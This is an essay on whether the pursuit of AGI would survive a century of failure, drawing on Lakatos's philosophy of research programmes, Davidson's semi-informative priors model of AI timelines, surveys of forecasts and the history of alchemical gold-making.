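# Would researchers stop pursuing AGI if it took a century? What keeps long research programmes going and what ends them

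## What it would mean to stop, and why a century is the test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Researchers were pursuing it decades before the term existed, usually under the name "human-level AI". If they kept failing for a century, they might abandon it, or they and their funders might carry on. The history of other long research programmes offers some evidence about which is more likely, though the answer depends a lot on what "abandon" means.

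Most accounts date the founding of artificial intelligence to a summer study at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1956, although scientists had met to discuss thinking machines before then. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon had proposed the study of what they called "artificial intelligence" in September 1955. They asked for two months and ten men, and hoped the group could make real headway in that summer on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. A century counted from Dartmouth ends in 2056, and seventy of those years have already passed.

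A century is a useful test because no career lasts that long. One scientist may stay with a hopeless problem for forty years out of stubbornness or to protect a reputation, but neither motive explains work that continues for three or four generations. If research is still going after a hundred years, someone has kept hiring and paying newcomers, and the newcomers have kept choosing the problem while knowing that their teachers' teachers failed to solve it.

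Failure here means only that AGI has not arrived. AI research has already produced plenty that people use and pay for, which gives the field reasons to continue that have little to do with AGI.

### Five events that "stopping" can name

A goal is the thing researchers aim at, an approach is a method of reaching it, and a field is the community doing the work. People can give up any one of these and keep the others, so "they stopped" can describe at least five different events:

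- The field closes. Its journals and conferences shut, and nobody trains successors.
- The field drops the goal. The same people keep their jobs and budgets but work towards nearer aims, a change known as goal displacement.
- Researchers drop an approach and try another way to the same goal.
- Funders withdraw, whatever the researchers themselves would prefer.
- A government or some other authority forbids the work.

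A research field can survive when its funders withdraw, as AI did during the "AI winters", chiefly in the mid-1970s and from the late 1980s.

Of the five, bans and department closures are among the easiest to see, because a ban has a date and a text and a closed department leaves an empty building. It is harder to tell when a field has dropped its goal, because it still holds its conferences under the old name and its members may not agree that anything has changed. None of the five need be permanent. Almost everyone can stop working on a goal without anyone having shown it to be impossible, and a later generation can take it up again. Twenty years with little work on a goal are therefore weak evidence that its pursuit has ended.

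### When it is reasonable to keep going

It can be reasonable to stay with a failing project. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) built a theory of science around that observation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) sets out in detail. Karl Popper had held that scientists should reject a theory once observation refutes it, but Lakatos objected that good scientists often keep it. Astronomers knew for decades that Newton's mechanics could not account for a shift in Mercury's orbit, and they kept the theory until Einstein offered something better. Copernicus's followers waited far longer for one of his theory's predictions to be confirmed. If the earth goes round the sun, nearby stars should appear to move slightly against distant ones over the year. Copernicus published in 1543, and nobody detected the movement until 1838.

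Lakatos concluded that the thing to judge is a research programme, a line of work that shares a goal and core assumptions and outlasts any single project or researcher. He held that each programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they may change at will. If the core and the belt together imply an observation that fails to appear, at least one of the claims must be false, but logic alone cannot determine which. Members of the programme assume the fault lies in the belt, revise it and try again.

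That theory alone would justify any amount of obstinacy, so Lakatos added a test. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that its predecessors and rivals did not, and if some of those predictions come true. His favourite example was Halley's comet, which returned when and where Halley had calculated from Newton's theory. A programme is degenerating if it yields no new predictions, or only false ones, and its members spend their effort explaining failures after the event. Lakatos put Marxism in this class. Its adherents explained the Hungarian rising of 1956, for example, only after it had happened.

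Lakatos wrote about theories, so his scheme needs some adapting to fit an attempt to build something. The hard core of AI is the Dartmouth organisers' starting conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Particular methods belong to the protective belt. When a method disappoints, researchers can blame the method and keep the conjecture, and they could do the same in 2056. The test is then whether each change of method brings new abilities that outsiders can confirm, or only a better account of why the last method fell short. On this reading, a field that kept producing new abilities could miss AGI for a hundred years and still be progressive throughout, having failed only by its founders' standard.

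Lakatos also described a slower way for a programme to go wrong, close to goal displacement. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out to show how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory. He stayed busy, but each problem he solved raised smaller ones, some of which he also solved, and he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos accepted that a programme may end up solving a different problem from the one it began with, so long as the new problem is more interesting and important. If a field swapped human-level AI for, say, better speech recognition, whether it had gone wrong would depend on how much one wanted each.

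Lakatos declined to say that people should leave a degenerating programme, because such programmes sometimes recover and nobody can tell at the time which ones will. He held that members may rationally stay as long as they admit that their predictions failed or that they have made no new ones. His friend Paul Feyerabend, also a philosopher of science, thought this undermined Lakatos's position. Requiring people to quit degenerating programmes will kill some that would have recovered, but if the verdict "degenerating" obliges nobody to do anything, Lakatos's view is hard to tell apart from "anything goes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no answer to this dilemma in Lakatos's surviving letters and treats it as an open problem.

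One episode suggests that Lakatos was right to be cautious about telling researchers what to do. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment was a degenerating programme. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that scores had risen between generations by far more than heredity could explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. If the inventor of the test could misjudge a programme that badly, a funding agency using it could too. Applied to AGI, Lakatos's theory can make sense of researchers who carry on for a very long time, but it gives no date by which they ought to stop.

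The philosopher Johannes Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, argued that the choice between progressive and degenerating leaves out a third condition. A stagnant programme yields few confirmed results although nothing is wrong with it. Branahl set four conditions:

1. The lack of results has lasted longer than people in the discipline regard as normal. One cautious yardstick is the remaining lifetime of those who proposed the theory.
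2. No rival programme is doing better.
3. The obstacle lies outside the programme, for example in the reach of instruments, in money or in the limits of human minds. A false core assumption or a badly posed problem does not qualify.
4. The prize is too valuable to give up, as continuing funds and young recruits indicate.

All of Branahl's detailed cases come from fundamental physics. Some theories predict particles at energies up to about 10¹⁵ gigaelectronvolts. Today's colliders reach roughly 10⁴, and the machine physicists hope to have in about forty years might reach 10⁵. The theories could be correct and still go untested for centuries.

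A century without AGI would easily meet the first condition if the field had also run out of new results. People would disagree about the third. A shortage of computing power would be an outside obstacle, and researchers who blamed it could reasonably wait for better machines. If the Dartmouth conjecture were false, no machine would ever be enough, but researchers might be unable to tell the two situations apart for a long time. The fourth condition has a different weakness for the present purpose. It uses continuing support as a sign that the work is worth supporting, so it cannot also explain why the support continues.

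### What could keep AGI from arriving even if it is possible

While Lakatos and Branahl asked whether researchers are right to persist, the philosopher David Chalmers asked in *The Singularity* (2010) what could prevent human-level AI if humans are able to create it. He argued that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate, and that because evolution produced intelligence without foresight, deliberate design should produce it faster. He concluded that human-level AI will exist "before long", by which he meant within centuries, "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create AI.

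Chalmers named three kinds of defeater, or things that could stop progress towards AGI. A disaster such as a nuclear war might set technology back enormously, people might be disinclined to go on, or somebody might actively prevent the work by legal, financial or military means. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to critics, divides defeaters into situational ones, including catastrophes and shortages of resources, and motivational ones, including lack of interest. He thought the motivational ones were more likely.

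His examples of disinclination mostly concern people who hold back because success looks close or dangerous. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports signs of that mood now, in a survey where more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Researchers who lost heart after a century of failure would also be disinclined, but for nearly the opposite reason, that AGI never seemed to get any nearer. Evidence that researchers want to stop because AGI may be near therefore doesn't show whether they would stop out of discouragement.

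Chalmers mentioned financial, intellectual and military competition as motives for building AI. He also recounted a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, about whether the American government might try to prevent human-level AI because of its risks. They agreed that it would not, since holding back would only raise the chance that a foreign power got there first. One conversation is weak evidence, but the reasoning applies to any rivals who cannot trust each other to stop, provided they think someone might succeed fairly soon. After a hundred years of failure, the fear of coming second would presumably be weaker, and military money might go elsewhere for that reason alone.

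A century of failure would leave Chalmers's own thesis intact. He conceded that every route to AI had proved surprisingly hard and that the field had a history of optimistic predictions followed by disappointment. When a critic objected that existing systems were still far from human level, he answered that this might count against AI arriving within years, and perhaps decades, but did little to count against it arriving within centuries. That seems fair, but it makes the thesis of little help in deciding when to give up.

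### Who has expected a long wait

In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over half.

Many working researchers were no more hopeful twelve years later. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences. Gates defined AGI only loosely. At some point in the interview, 75% said that humanity would build it eventually. Of those, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% in more than 200, while 28% gave a very wide range. Some gave more than one answer, so these figures total more than 100%. Another 22% of all interviewees thought it would never happen, most often because they could not see present progress leading there.

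Everyone who answered "50 to 200 years" in 2022 was placing AGI in 2072 or later, after the field's hundredth anniversary and, in most cases, after the end of their own careers. They were still writing AI papers, as were the people who thought AGI would never come. So for a large part of the field, the expectation of reaching AGI cannot have been the main reason for working on AI. The numbers are only a rough guide, because the opinions were not very firm. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine went on to estimate when it might. The main questions also did not cover whether a long wait would make anyone quit.

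Expectations have since changed considerably. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. The survey counted a system as AGI only if it was commercially available and outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that before 2100. If it did happen, the median expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

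Someone who held exactly the median expert's views would give AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065. The century ends in 2056, so that person would put the chance of AGI arriving within it at close to 50%.

The panel's dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic.

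Other forecasters now give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project revised its estimates in November 2026, after the evaluation organisation METR calculated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, largely because AI was speeding up the research. The revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published the same month, reports experts saying that superintelligent AI, which would go well beyond AGI, could come as soon as 2027.

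Many informed people now expect AGI within years rather than a century. If they are right, nobody will find out whether researchers would have pursued it for a hundred years, so the evidence about persistence has to come from the seventy years of AI research so far and from older pursuits that lasted longer.

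## How a hundred years without success should change expectations

A century without AGI should lower anyone's estimate of the chance of achieving it, but the size of the drop depends mostly on how likely they thought it was at the start. Tom Davidson (2021) built a simple model of this relationship in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

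Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since been told once a year how much work went into AI and whether anyone had built AGI. This person can use common sense and the history of other technologies, but knows nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked how likely AGI should seem to such a person. The answer is a prior, a starting estimate that evidence about actual progress should raise or lower, so none of the model's numbers is a current forecast.

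### From Laplace's rule to a first-trial probability

In the simplest version of the model, each calendar year of sustained AI research is a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Each failure is a reason to lower the estimate of that chance.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace (1749–1827) proposed a rule for cases like this, in which one knows only the record of past trials. He treated every possible value of the unknown chance of success, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then 1/(n + 2). An easy way to remember the rule is to imagine one success and one failure before the real trials began, so that after n real failures, one observation out of n + 2 is a success.

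The rule gives silly results for AGI. Before the first trial n is zero, so the chance of success is one half. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) calculates that, under the rule with one-year trials, the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten. The answer also depends on how long a trial lasts. With two-year trials, the chance of success in the first decade drops to 83%, and with one-month trials it rises to 99%, although nothing about the research has changed.

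Davidson kept Laplace's way of learning from failure and replaced the one half. His first-trial probability is the chance that a sensible person would have given, before any work began, that the first year of serious effort would succeed. If it is 1/N, one can pretend to have seen N earlier trials of which exactly one succeeded. Real failures then add to the total, so after n of them:

chance of success in the next year = 1/(N + n)

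To find the chance of a long run of failures, one multiplies the chances of failing in each year. These are (N − 1)/N for the first year, N/(N + 1) for the second, (N + 1)/(N + 2) for the third, and so on. Each top line cancels the bottom line before it, which leaves:

chance of no success in n years = (N − 1)/(N + n − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. The second formula also makes N easy to interpret, because the chance of success within the first N − 1 years is always 50%.

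### The effect of a century of failure

Davidson's central estimate of the first-trial probability was 1/300, which implies a 299/399, or 75%, chance of no success in 100 years. Someone who held this view in 1956 would have thought a century of failure likely, and would learn rather little from it. Their estimate of the yearly chance of success would fall from 1/300 to 1/400. They would still see about an 11% chance of AGI in the next 50 years, compared with 14% for the first 50.

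A researcher starting a forty-year career when the field began would have had about a 12% chance of seeing AGI before retiring. For someone starting after a hundred years of failure, the chance would be 9%. Anyone willing to join at 12% would probably also join at 9%, if the chance of success was what attracted them. To a funder who cared only about AGI, a year of research would be worth a quarter less than it was at the beginning, which would change the funding decision only if the original case had been marginal.

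The goal does come to look further away. In 1956 this person would have expected to wait 299 years for an even chance of success. After a century of failure, they would expect to wait another 399 years, because each failed year adds a year to the wait.

The same formulas give very different results for people who began with other expectations:

| First-trial probability | Success in first 50 years | Success in first 100 years | Yearly chance after 100 failures | Success in the 50 years after that |
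|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 98% | 99% | 1/102 | 33% |
| 1/50 | 51% | 67% | 1/150 | 25% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 50% | 1/200 | 20% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 25% | 1/400 | 11% |
| 1/1000 | 5% | 9% | 1/1100 | 4% |

Someone who began with Laplace's one half would have given a century of failure only a 1% chance, and afterwards would put the yearly chance of success at about a fiftieth of its starting value. Yet this person is still the most hopeful in the table about the following 50 years. The formulas are based on the assumption that AGI must arrive eventually if people keep trying, so even a century of failure cannot lead this person to conclude that it never will.

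Davidson therefore added the possibility that AGI is impossible, and raised its probability with each failure. Suppose two people both start with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible, but differ on how likely the first trial is to succeed if it is possible. After a hundred failures, the one who put that chance at 1/300 would be 25% sure that AGI is impossible, and would give it about an 8% chance of arriving in the next 50 years. The one who put it at one half would be 96% sure that AGI is impossible, and would give it about a 1% chance. So people who expected quick success would have much more reason to give up after a century than people who expected a long wait.

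The formulas above assume one imaginary success, which Davidson calls a "virtual success", but this number can be chosen separately from the first guess. Assuming more virtual successes means being more confident about how difficult the problem is, so failures change the estimate less. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, a hundred failures bring the yearly chance down to 1/200 if there is one virtual success, to 1/110 if there are ten, and to 1/1100 if there is only a tenth of one. Davidson found ten and a tenth unreasonable and preferred values between a half and one. At a half, his central estimate of 1/300 would fall to 1/500 after a century, which is a bigger drop than with one virtual success but hardly a reason to stop the research.

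Calendar years are also a crude measure of effort, since a year in which ten people worked on AGI counts the same as a year in which a hundred thousand did. Davidson's alternative counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far as a trial. Many such trials happen every year in a fast-growing field, so a century without success should lower expectations more than the simple model implies. If the field has shrunk to a few enthusiasts, continued failure shows little because very few trials are happening. This difference would matter a good deal in 2056, since the century of failed AI research might have included long stretches of neglect or might have had a large and growing workforce throughout.

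### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

Nearly everything in the model depends on the first-trial probability, which nobody can observe, so Davidson estimated it from the records of comparable efforts. He thought the most relevant were explicit attempts by a serious scientific or engineering field to develop an ambitious but feasible technology. He counted a technology as feasible if a large proportion of experts thought it would eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion thought it might take only decades.

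*Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to the report, lists some large achievements and how long each took. For example, physicists knew nothing of the strong nuclear force in 1930 and had built an atom bomb by 1945. Nobody had managed sustained, controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine before 1900, and people landed on the moon in 1969. Chemists went from Lavoisier's definition of an element in 1789 to Mendeleev's periodic table in 1871. The mean across the full list was 78 years. Taken at face value, this suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

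Davidson admitted that he chose these cases because they had succeeded. The list leaves out the many research efforts that failed, so it can show how long success takes when it comes, but not how often it comes. He said that he would ideally have gathered data on the success rate of fields with ambitious goals, and offered the list as an aid to intuition instead. He divided his estimate by three to allow for the missing failures. He also considered that AGI might be harder than anything on the list, or might require thousands of separate systems, each for a narrow task. Taking all of this into account, he arrived at 1/300.

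The division by three is a guess, and the 78-year figure is itself weak evidence about how long a field takes to reach a goal it announced in advance. Several of the entries measure how long a working invention took to spread. The steam engine's interval runs from the first commercial engine in 1712 to 1860, when steam supplied 80% of power in the United States. Solar power's runs from the first panel in 1881 to 2017. Both inventions worked at the start of the interval, whereas AI researchers would still have no working AGI after a century of failure. Other entries, such as the discovery of the particles and forces that make up matter, were not goals that anyone had set at the start.

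Davidson checked the result against other kinds of evidence. If researchers were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and the expected number arriving in the next decade was below 0.5, the first-trial probability for each should be below about 1/100. The rarity of inventions that change the nature of work suggested a ceiling of about 1/130. Data on well-known mathematical conjectures gave about 1/170, though he considered that comparison the least informative. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

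### Whether persistence is a good sign

A year counts as a trial in Davidson's model only if a serious field spent it trying to build AGI, so the trials would stop if researchers gave up. He took this as a reason for some optimism, because he would not expect the effort to last long if AI were a "non-starter". A large number of trials, even a hundred years of failed ones, would therefore suggest that AGI, "or something in its vicinity", was a promising thing to work on.

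Davidson's formulas count only the failures and omit the encouraging evidence, which he named as a drawback of his models. Persistence affects the result only informally, as one of his reasons for not setting the first-trial probability lower.

How much a field's persistence should count depends on how much more often promising fields last than hopeless ones. After a century of failure, the patient person from earlier gives a 25% chance that AGI is impossible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of fields with an achievable but distant goal would keep going for a century, but only 30% of those with an impossible goal would. Learning that AI research had kept going should then cut the estimate from 25% to 10%. That is half of what it was before any research began, so the field's persistence would have more than offset its failures. If hopeless fields last just as often as promising ones,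 the estimate should stay at 25%.

There are several reasons to suspect that the difference is small. Alchemists spent centuries trying to make gold by methods that could not work. The 2022 interviews showed that some AI researchers keep working without expecting AGI at all. Salaries, publications and useful by-products can keep people at work whatever the prospects of the original goal, as Davidson partly concedes with the phrase about the "vicinity". A field might last a century because something near AGI was profitable. Persistence is better evidence when the people persisting could easily leave, know how badly the work has gone and stand to lose something if they are wrong.

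Another difficulty is that some fields disappear. A programme abandoned after twenty years never reaches its hundredth trial, so anyone who studies only century-old programmes is studying survivors. Those survivors will be unusually promising if the other programmes closed because researchers had seen that they were hopeless. But if the others closed because a sponsor died or a war ended, a programme's survival shows little except that its funding lasted. To use Davidson's inference, one must already know why people stay and why they leave, and only the histories of particular programmes can show this.

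### The brain as an existence proof

Davidson had a better reason than researchers' persistence for thinking that AGI is possible. The human brain is a physical object with general intelligence, so general intelligence cannot be impossible as such. People who look for the elixir of life have no comparable example. Because of the brain's example and the opinion of most experts, he gave only a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible in his central estimate, and 20% in his most pessimistic one.

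He noted one gap in the argument, which is that the brain is biological, so its existence doesn't show that a non-biological system could do the same. Chalmers would presumably give very little weight to the possibility that none could.

The larger limitation is that the brain is evidence that AGI is possible, but almost no evidence about whether human engineers need fifty years or five thousand to build it. Someone could be certain that AGI is possible and still choose a first-trial probability of 1/3000. The brain's existence does, however, keep a century of failure from becoming a strong case for impossibility. With an initial probability of 10% that AGI is impossible and a first-trial probability of 1/300 if it is possible, a hundred failures raise the probability of impossibility only to 13%.

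### Objections to the model

Many readers will dislike the assumption that AGI, if it had not already arrived, was as likely to arrive in 1957 as in any later year. One commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the version of Epoch AI's explanation on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that the earliest attempts at any particular invention have essentially no chance of success. The commenter's example was the electric light bulb, which thousands of ancient Greeks would not have produced in hundreds of years of work. Success became possible only as materials and theory improved, and eventually it was almost inevitable. Another commenter replied that Thomas Edison tried thousands of plant materials as filaments, each with a similar chance of working. The first answered that Edison's search was a short episode near the end of a much longer effort, and that assuming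 a constant chance is reasonable only over periods that short.

The objector seems to be right about the light bulb, and the point is relevant to a century of failure to build AGI. If the groundwork for a technology takes eighty years, we should expect eighty years without success even when the work is going well.

Davidson anticipated this complaint. His simplest answer was to start counting later, say in 1966, if success was impossible in the first decade. He also built versions of the model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, in any order or one after another. In these versions, the yearly chance of success starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. When he set them to give the same 25% chance of success in the first century as the simple model, the yearly chances differed by less than a factor of two after about fifty years.

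The agreement holds only because the person in isolation doesn't know how many of the steps are complete, so after a few decades there might be only one left. Knowing that several remained would lower the chance of finishing soon. Davidson worked out a case in which each unfinished part had started with a 50% first-trial probability and remained unfinished after 64 years of work. With one part left, the chance of finishing in the next 16 years was 20%. With three independent parts left, it was 0.8%, though the chance of finishing within a hundred years was still 22%. Researchers who knew what was missing could therefore reasonably be very pessimistic about succeeding during their next grant and still be moderately optimistic about the next century.

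The same critic on LessWrong also doubted that a "first trial" is a clear enough event to have a sensible probability, or that such a number could be informative about all the later trials. Davidson conceded much of this. He called all his arguments for the number fairly weak and said one could reasonably differ from his estimates by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more. Across that factor-of-three range, the chance of AGI within a century runs from 10%, for a first-trial probability of 1/900, to 50%, for 1/100. He argued that a rough estimate is still better than none, and that several weak arguments can together rule out the extremes.

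With one virtual success, a hundred years of failure at most halves the yearly chance of AGI across his whole preferred range. Someone who thinks AGI is nearly hopeless after a century must either have thought so at the start or be relying on evidence from outside the model.

Davidson excluded from his estimates what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what researchers expect, though he acknowledged that some people consider this the most important evidence. After combining several ways of counting trials, his central estimates were an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled that his report gave significantly later dates than other Open Philanthropy reports that looked at computing power in detail. The experts surveyed in 2026, who could take progress into account, were far more hopeful about reaching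 AGI this century.

The exclusion is awkward for a hundred-year test because it makes two very different centuries count the same. In one, every decade's machines can do things that the previous decade's could not. In the other, researchers produce nothing after the first few years. Lakatos would have judged the two very differently, but in Davidson's formulas each is a hundred failures, and the chance of success in the next year is 1/400 in both cases.

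## Alchemy: centuries of work on making gold

People tried to turn cheaper metals into gold for at least fourteen hundred years, from about AD 300 until well into the eighteenth century, and nobody succeeded. Historians call this chrysopoeia, from the Greek for gold-making. It was the most famous part of alchemy, which also included making medicines, acids, glass and alloys. Alchemists usually aimed to prepare the philosophers' stone, a substance that would supposedly turn any metal into gold.

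The idea of making real gold emerged only in the third century, according to Distillations' *Gold, Secrecy, and Prestige*. Artisans in Egypt had earlier written down recipes for imitating gold and silver with cheaper materials. Zosimos of Panopolis, who worked in Egypt around AD 300, is the first gold-maker about whom historians know much. In *The Secrets of Alchemy*, the historian and chemist Lawrence Principe (2013) sees a coherent research programme in Zosimos's surviving writings. Zosimos had one central goal, identified the practical obstacles and used theory to look for ways round them. Craftsmen knew that the vapour from a heated zinc-bearing earth turns copper into golden-coloured brass. Zosimos took a close interest in how vapours act on solids, and Principe suggests that he was looking for a similar process that would change the metal itself.

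### Why gold-making looked possible

Alchemists thought that metals were compounds. In the best-known version of the theory, every metal consisted of mercury and sulphur, and metals differed only in the purity and proportions of these ingredients. Anyone who could adjust these should then be able to turn lead into gold. Mining seemed to confirm this, because lead ore often contained some silver, and silver ore some gold, as if metals slowly ripened underground. In Lakatos's terms, the idea that metals were compounds was the hard core of the programme, and particular recipes belonged to the protective belt.

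If anything, the new science of the seventeenth century made gold-making look more plausible. Many natural philosophers thought that all substances were made of the same universal matter. Principe (2015) points out in *Transmuting Chymistry into Chemistry* that this implied anything could be turned into anything else. Robert Boyle, one of the founders of modern chemistry, held this view of matter and looked for the philosophers' stone for forty years. Principe (2017) recounts in *Rêves d'or* that Boyle also said he had seen lead become gold three times. Boyle must have been mistaken or deceived, but his contemporaries had good reason to take a witness of his standing seriously.

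Alchemists could nearly always blame a failed experiment on the recipe. They wrote in code and allegory to keep their knowledge from the unworthy, so a reader whose experiment failed might have misread the text. Impure materials were another common problem. Around 1350 the Franciscan friar John of Rupescissa described how to make a substance "white as snow" from mercury, vitriol and saltpetre. His instructions fail in a modern laboratory because the product, mercuric chloride, requires common salt, which he did not list. Principe thinks that either John's saltpetre contained salt or he left salt out of the recipe to protect the secret.

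Excuses of this kind were often correct, which made it very hard to learn from failure. In Davidson's terms, an alchemist who believed he had misread the recipe would not count the attempt as a trial, so he could fail for a lifetime without becoming much more pessimistic.

### Who paid, and what they got for it

Some alchemists paid for their own experiments in the hope of getting rich. John of Rupescissa wanted gold to help the Church survive the coming of the Antichrist. Other alchemists worked for princes. Tara Nummedal's *Alchemy and Authority* describes the alchemical "entrepreneurs" of the Holy Roman Empire in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, who made a living by selling techniques, inventions and cures. Their patrons included Emperor Rudolf II, Elector Augustus of Saxony and Duke Julius of Braunschweig-Wolfenbüttel.

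These princes wanted more sources of income for their states, and they supported mining, metallurgy and alchemy at the same time. Dym (2010) explains in *Toward a Social History of Alchemy*, a review of Nummedal's book, that people at the time could not easily tell smelting techniques from alchemy. The metallurgist Lazarus Ercker, an authority on assaying (measuring the metal content of ores), promoted a new process at the Dresden court in much the same language as the alchemists who competed with him for patronage. Alchemists and patrons signed contracts like those for mining projects. A prince who invested in several such schemes could lose money on gold-making and still profit from a better furnace.

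Some patrons took their alchemists to court. Nummedal found about eleven cases of alchemical fraud in four German principalities between 1575 and 1606, and argues that the people involved distinguished fraud from legitimate alchemy. That distinction probably helped alchemy survive, since a patron who lost his money could conclude he had hired a cheat and look for an honest alchemist.

The workshops also produced a good deal that was useful:

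- **Apparatus.** Zosimos described equipment for distilling, filtering and vaporising substances. He credited an earlier alchemist, Maria, with many of the techniques, including the hot-water bath that cooks still call a bain-marie.
- **Alcohol and medicines.** John of Rupescissa distilled wine into what he called "burning water". He noted that it kept meat from rotting, and hoped that it would also protect people from illness and premature ageing.
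- **Acids and coloured glass.** *Three Millennia of Nanocrystals* cites a few studies that trace some of the oldest recipes for pure sulphuric, nitric and hydrochloric acid to a ninth-century manuscript attributed to the alchemist al-Razi. The same manuscript may contain one of the earliest descriptions of red glass coloured with gold. One historian has linked that glass to the search for the philosophers' stone, which people often imagined as ruby-like.
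- **Metallurgy.** The search for gold overlapped with the everyday work of testing ores and separating metals.

These intermediate products gave people reasons to keep paying for laboratories, but none brought anyone closer to making gold. A ruler in 1600 would have been wrong to take thirteen centuries of effort as a sign that success was likely.

### The Paris Academy gives up gold-making in public

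Public work on gold-making ended in France around 1720, mainly because of events at the Académie Royale des Sciences in Paris. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's minister, founded the Academy in 1666 and barred its members from only two subjects, astrological prediction and the philosophers' stone. Samuel Duclos, its leading chemist, worked on the stone anyway, in the Academy's laboratory. Two later ministers repeated the ban, in 1686 and 1692. The second minister explained that the king did not want people to believe his coins contained manufactured gold.

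The chemists ignored all three orders. Wilhelm Homberg, the Academy's chief chemist from 1691 to 1715, studied transmutation throughout his career and claimed to have turned some mercury into gold. His pupil and patron was the Duke of Orléans, the king's nephew, who built a laboratory where the two men tried to turn silver into gold with an enormous burning lens. Homberg also laid the foundations for standardising the reagents used in chemical analysis. *Die materielle Kultur der Alchemie*, a review essay that discusses Principe's biography of Homberg, reports that gold-makers did some of the Academy's most important research around 1700, while chemists working on medicines often accepted outdated theories uncritically.

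Bernard de Fontenelle, the Academy's secretary and public spokesman, had more success than the ministers. Chemistry had a poor reputation. Plays and paintings often showed chemists as cheats or fools, and the police had arrested several for poisoning. Fontenelle wanted chemistry to be respectable, and gold-making was an embarrassment. When Homberg died in 1715, Fontenelle wrote in his eulogy that Homberg had been too capable to aspire to the philosophers' stone, although Homberg had described his attempts at transmutation in print.

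On 15 April 1722 Homberg's former student Étienne-François Geoffroy read a paper on frauds concerning the philosophers' stone. He described gold hidden under the false bottoms of crucibles and inside hollow stirring rods. The paper contained no new research, although historians have often treated it as the final blow to alchemy. Geoffroy had copied most of it from a 1617 book by Michael Maier, who wanted to help his fellow gold-makers tell true transmutations from false ones. Geoffroy did not say that all gold-making was fraudulent, and he owned more than seventy books on the subject.

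Principe argues that the paper was mainly an exercise in public relations. Geoffroy read it at one of the Academy's twice-yearly public meetings, where members normally presented research. The timing also mattered because of a rumour that the Duke of Orléans, the Regent of France, had ordered the Academy's chemists to make gold. He had backed the financier John Law, whose bank began to collapse in 1720 because France did not have enough gold to cover the bank's notes. When the Academy published Geoffroy's mild paper in 1724, Fontenelle added a scathing commentary on "les alchimistes".

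Fontenelle's choice of words also had a lasting effect. *Alchemy vs. chemistry* (Newman and Principe, 1998) found that seventeenth-century writers did not yet use "alchemy" and "chemistry" for separate subjects. Geoffroy himself called gold-makers "philosophical chemists". Within about fifteen years of Fontenelle's commentary, French writers were treating chemistry as an admirable science and alchemy as an old superstition.

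### Refuted, or merely disreputable?

Principe disagrees with older histories of science, which treated alchemy as an obvious error whose disappearance needed no explanation. He finds no experiment or theory from the decades around 1720 that ruled out transmutation. Critics in the seventeenth century were still using some of the theoretical objections that alchemists had discussed in the thirteenth. In his view, the change was that attacks on gold-making relied more on ridicule and accusations of fraud, and that a powerful institution now had a reason to repeat them.

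He makes a good case that nobody had refuted gold-making, but the long record of failure probably did more to end the pursuit than his account suggests. Fontenelle could call all gold-makers impostors because none of them could make gold on request in front of sceptics. If Homberg could have done that, gold-making would hardly have struggled for respectability.

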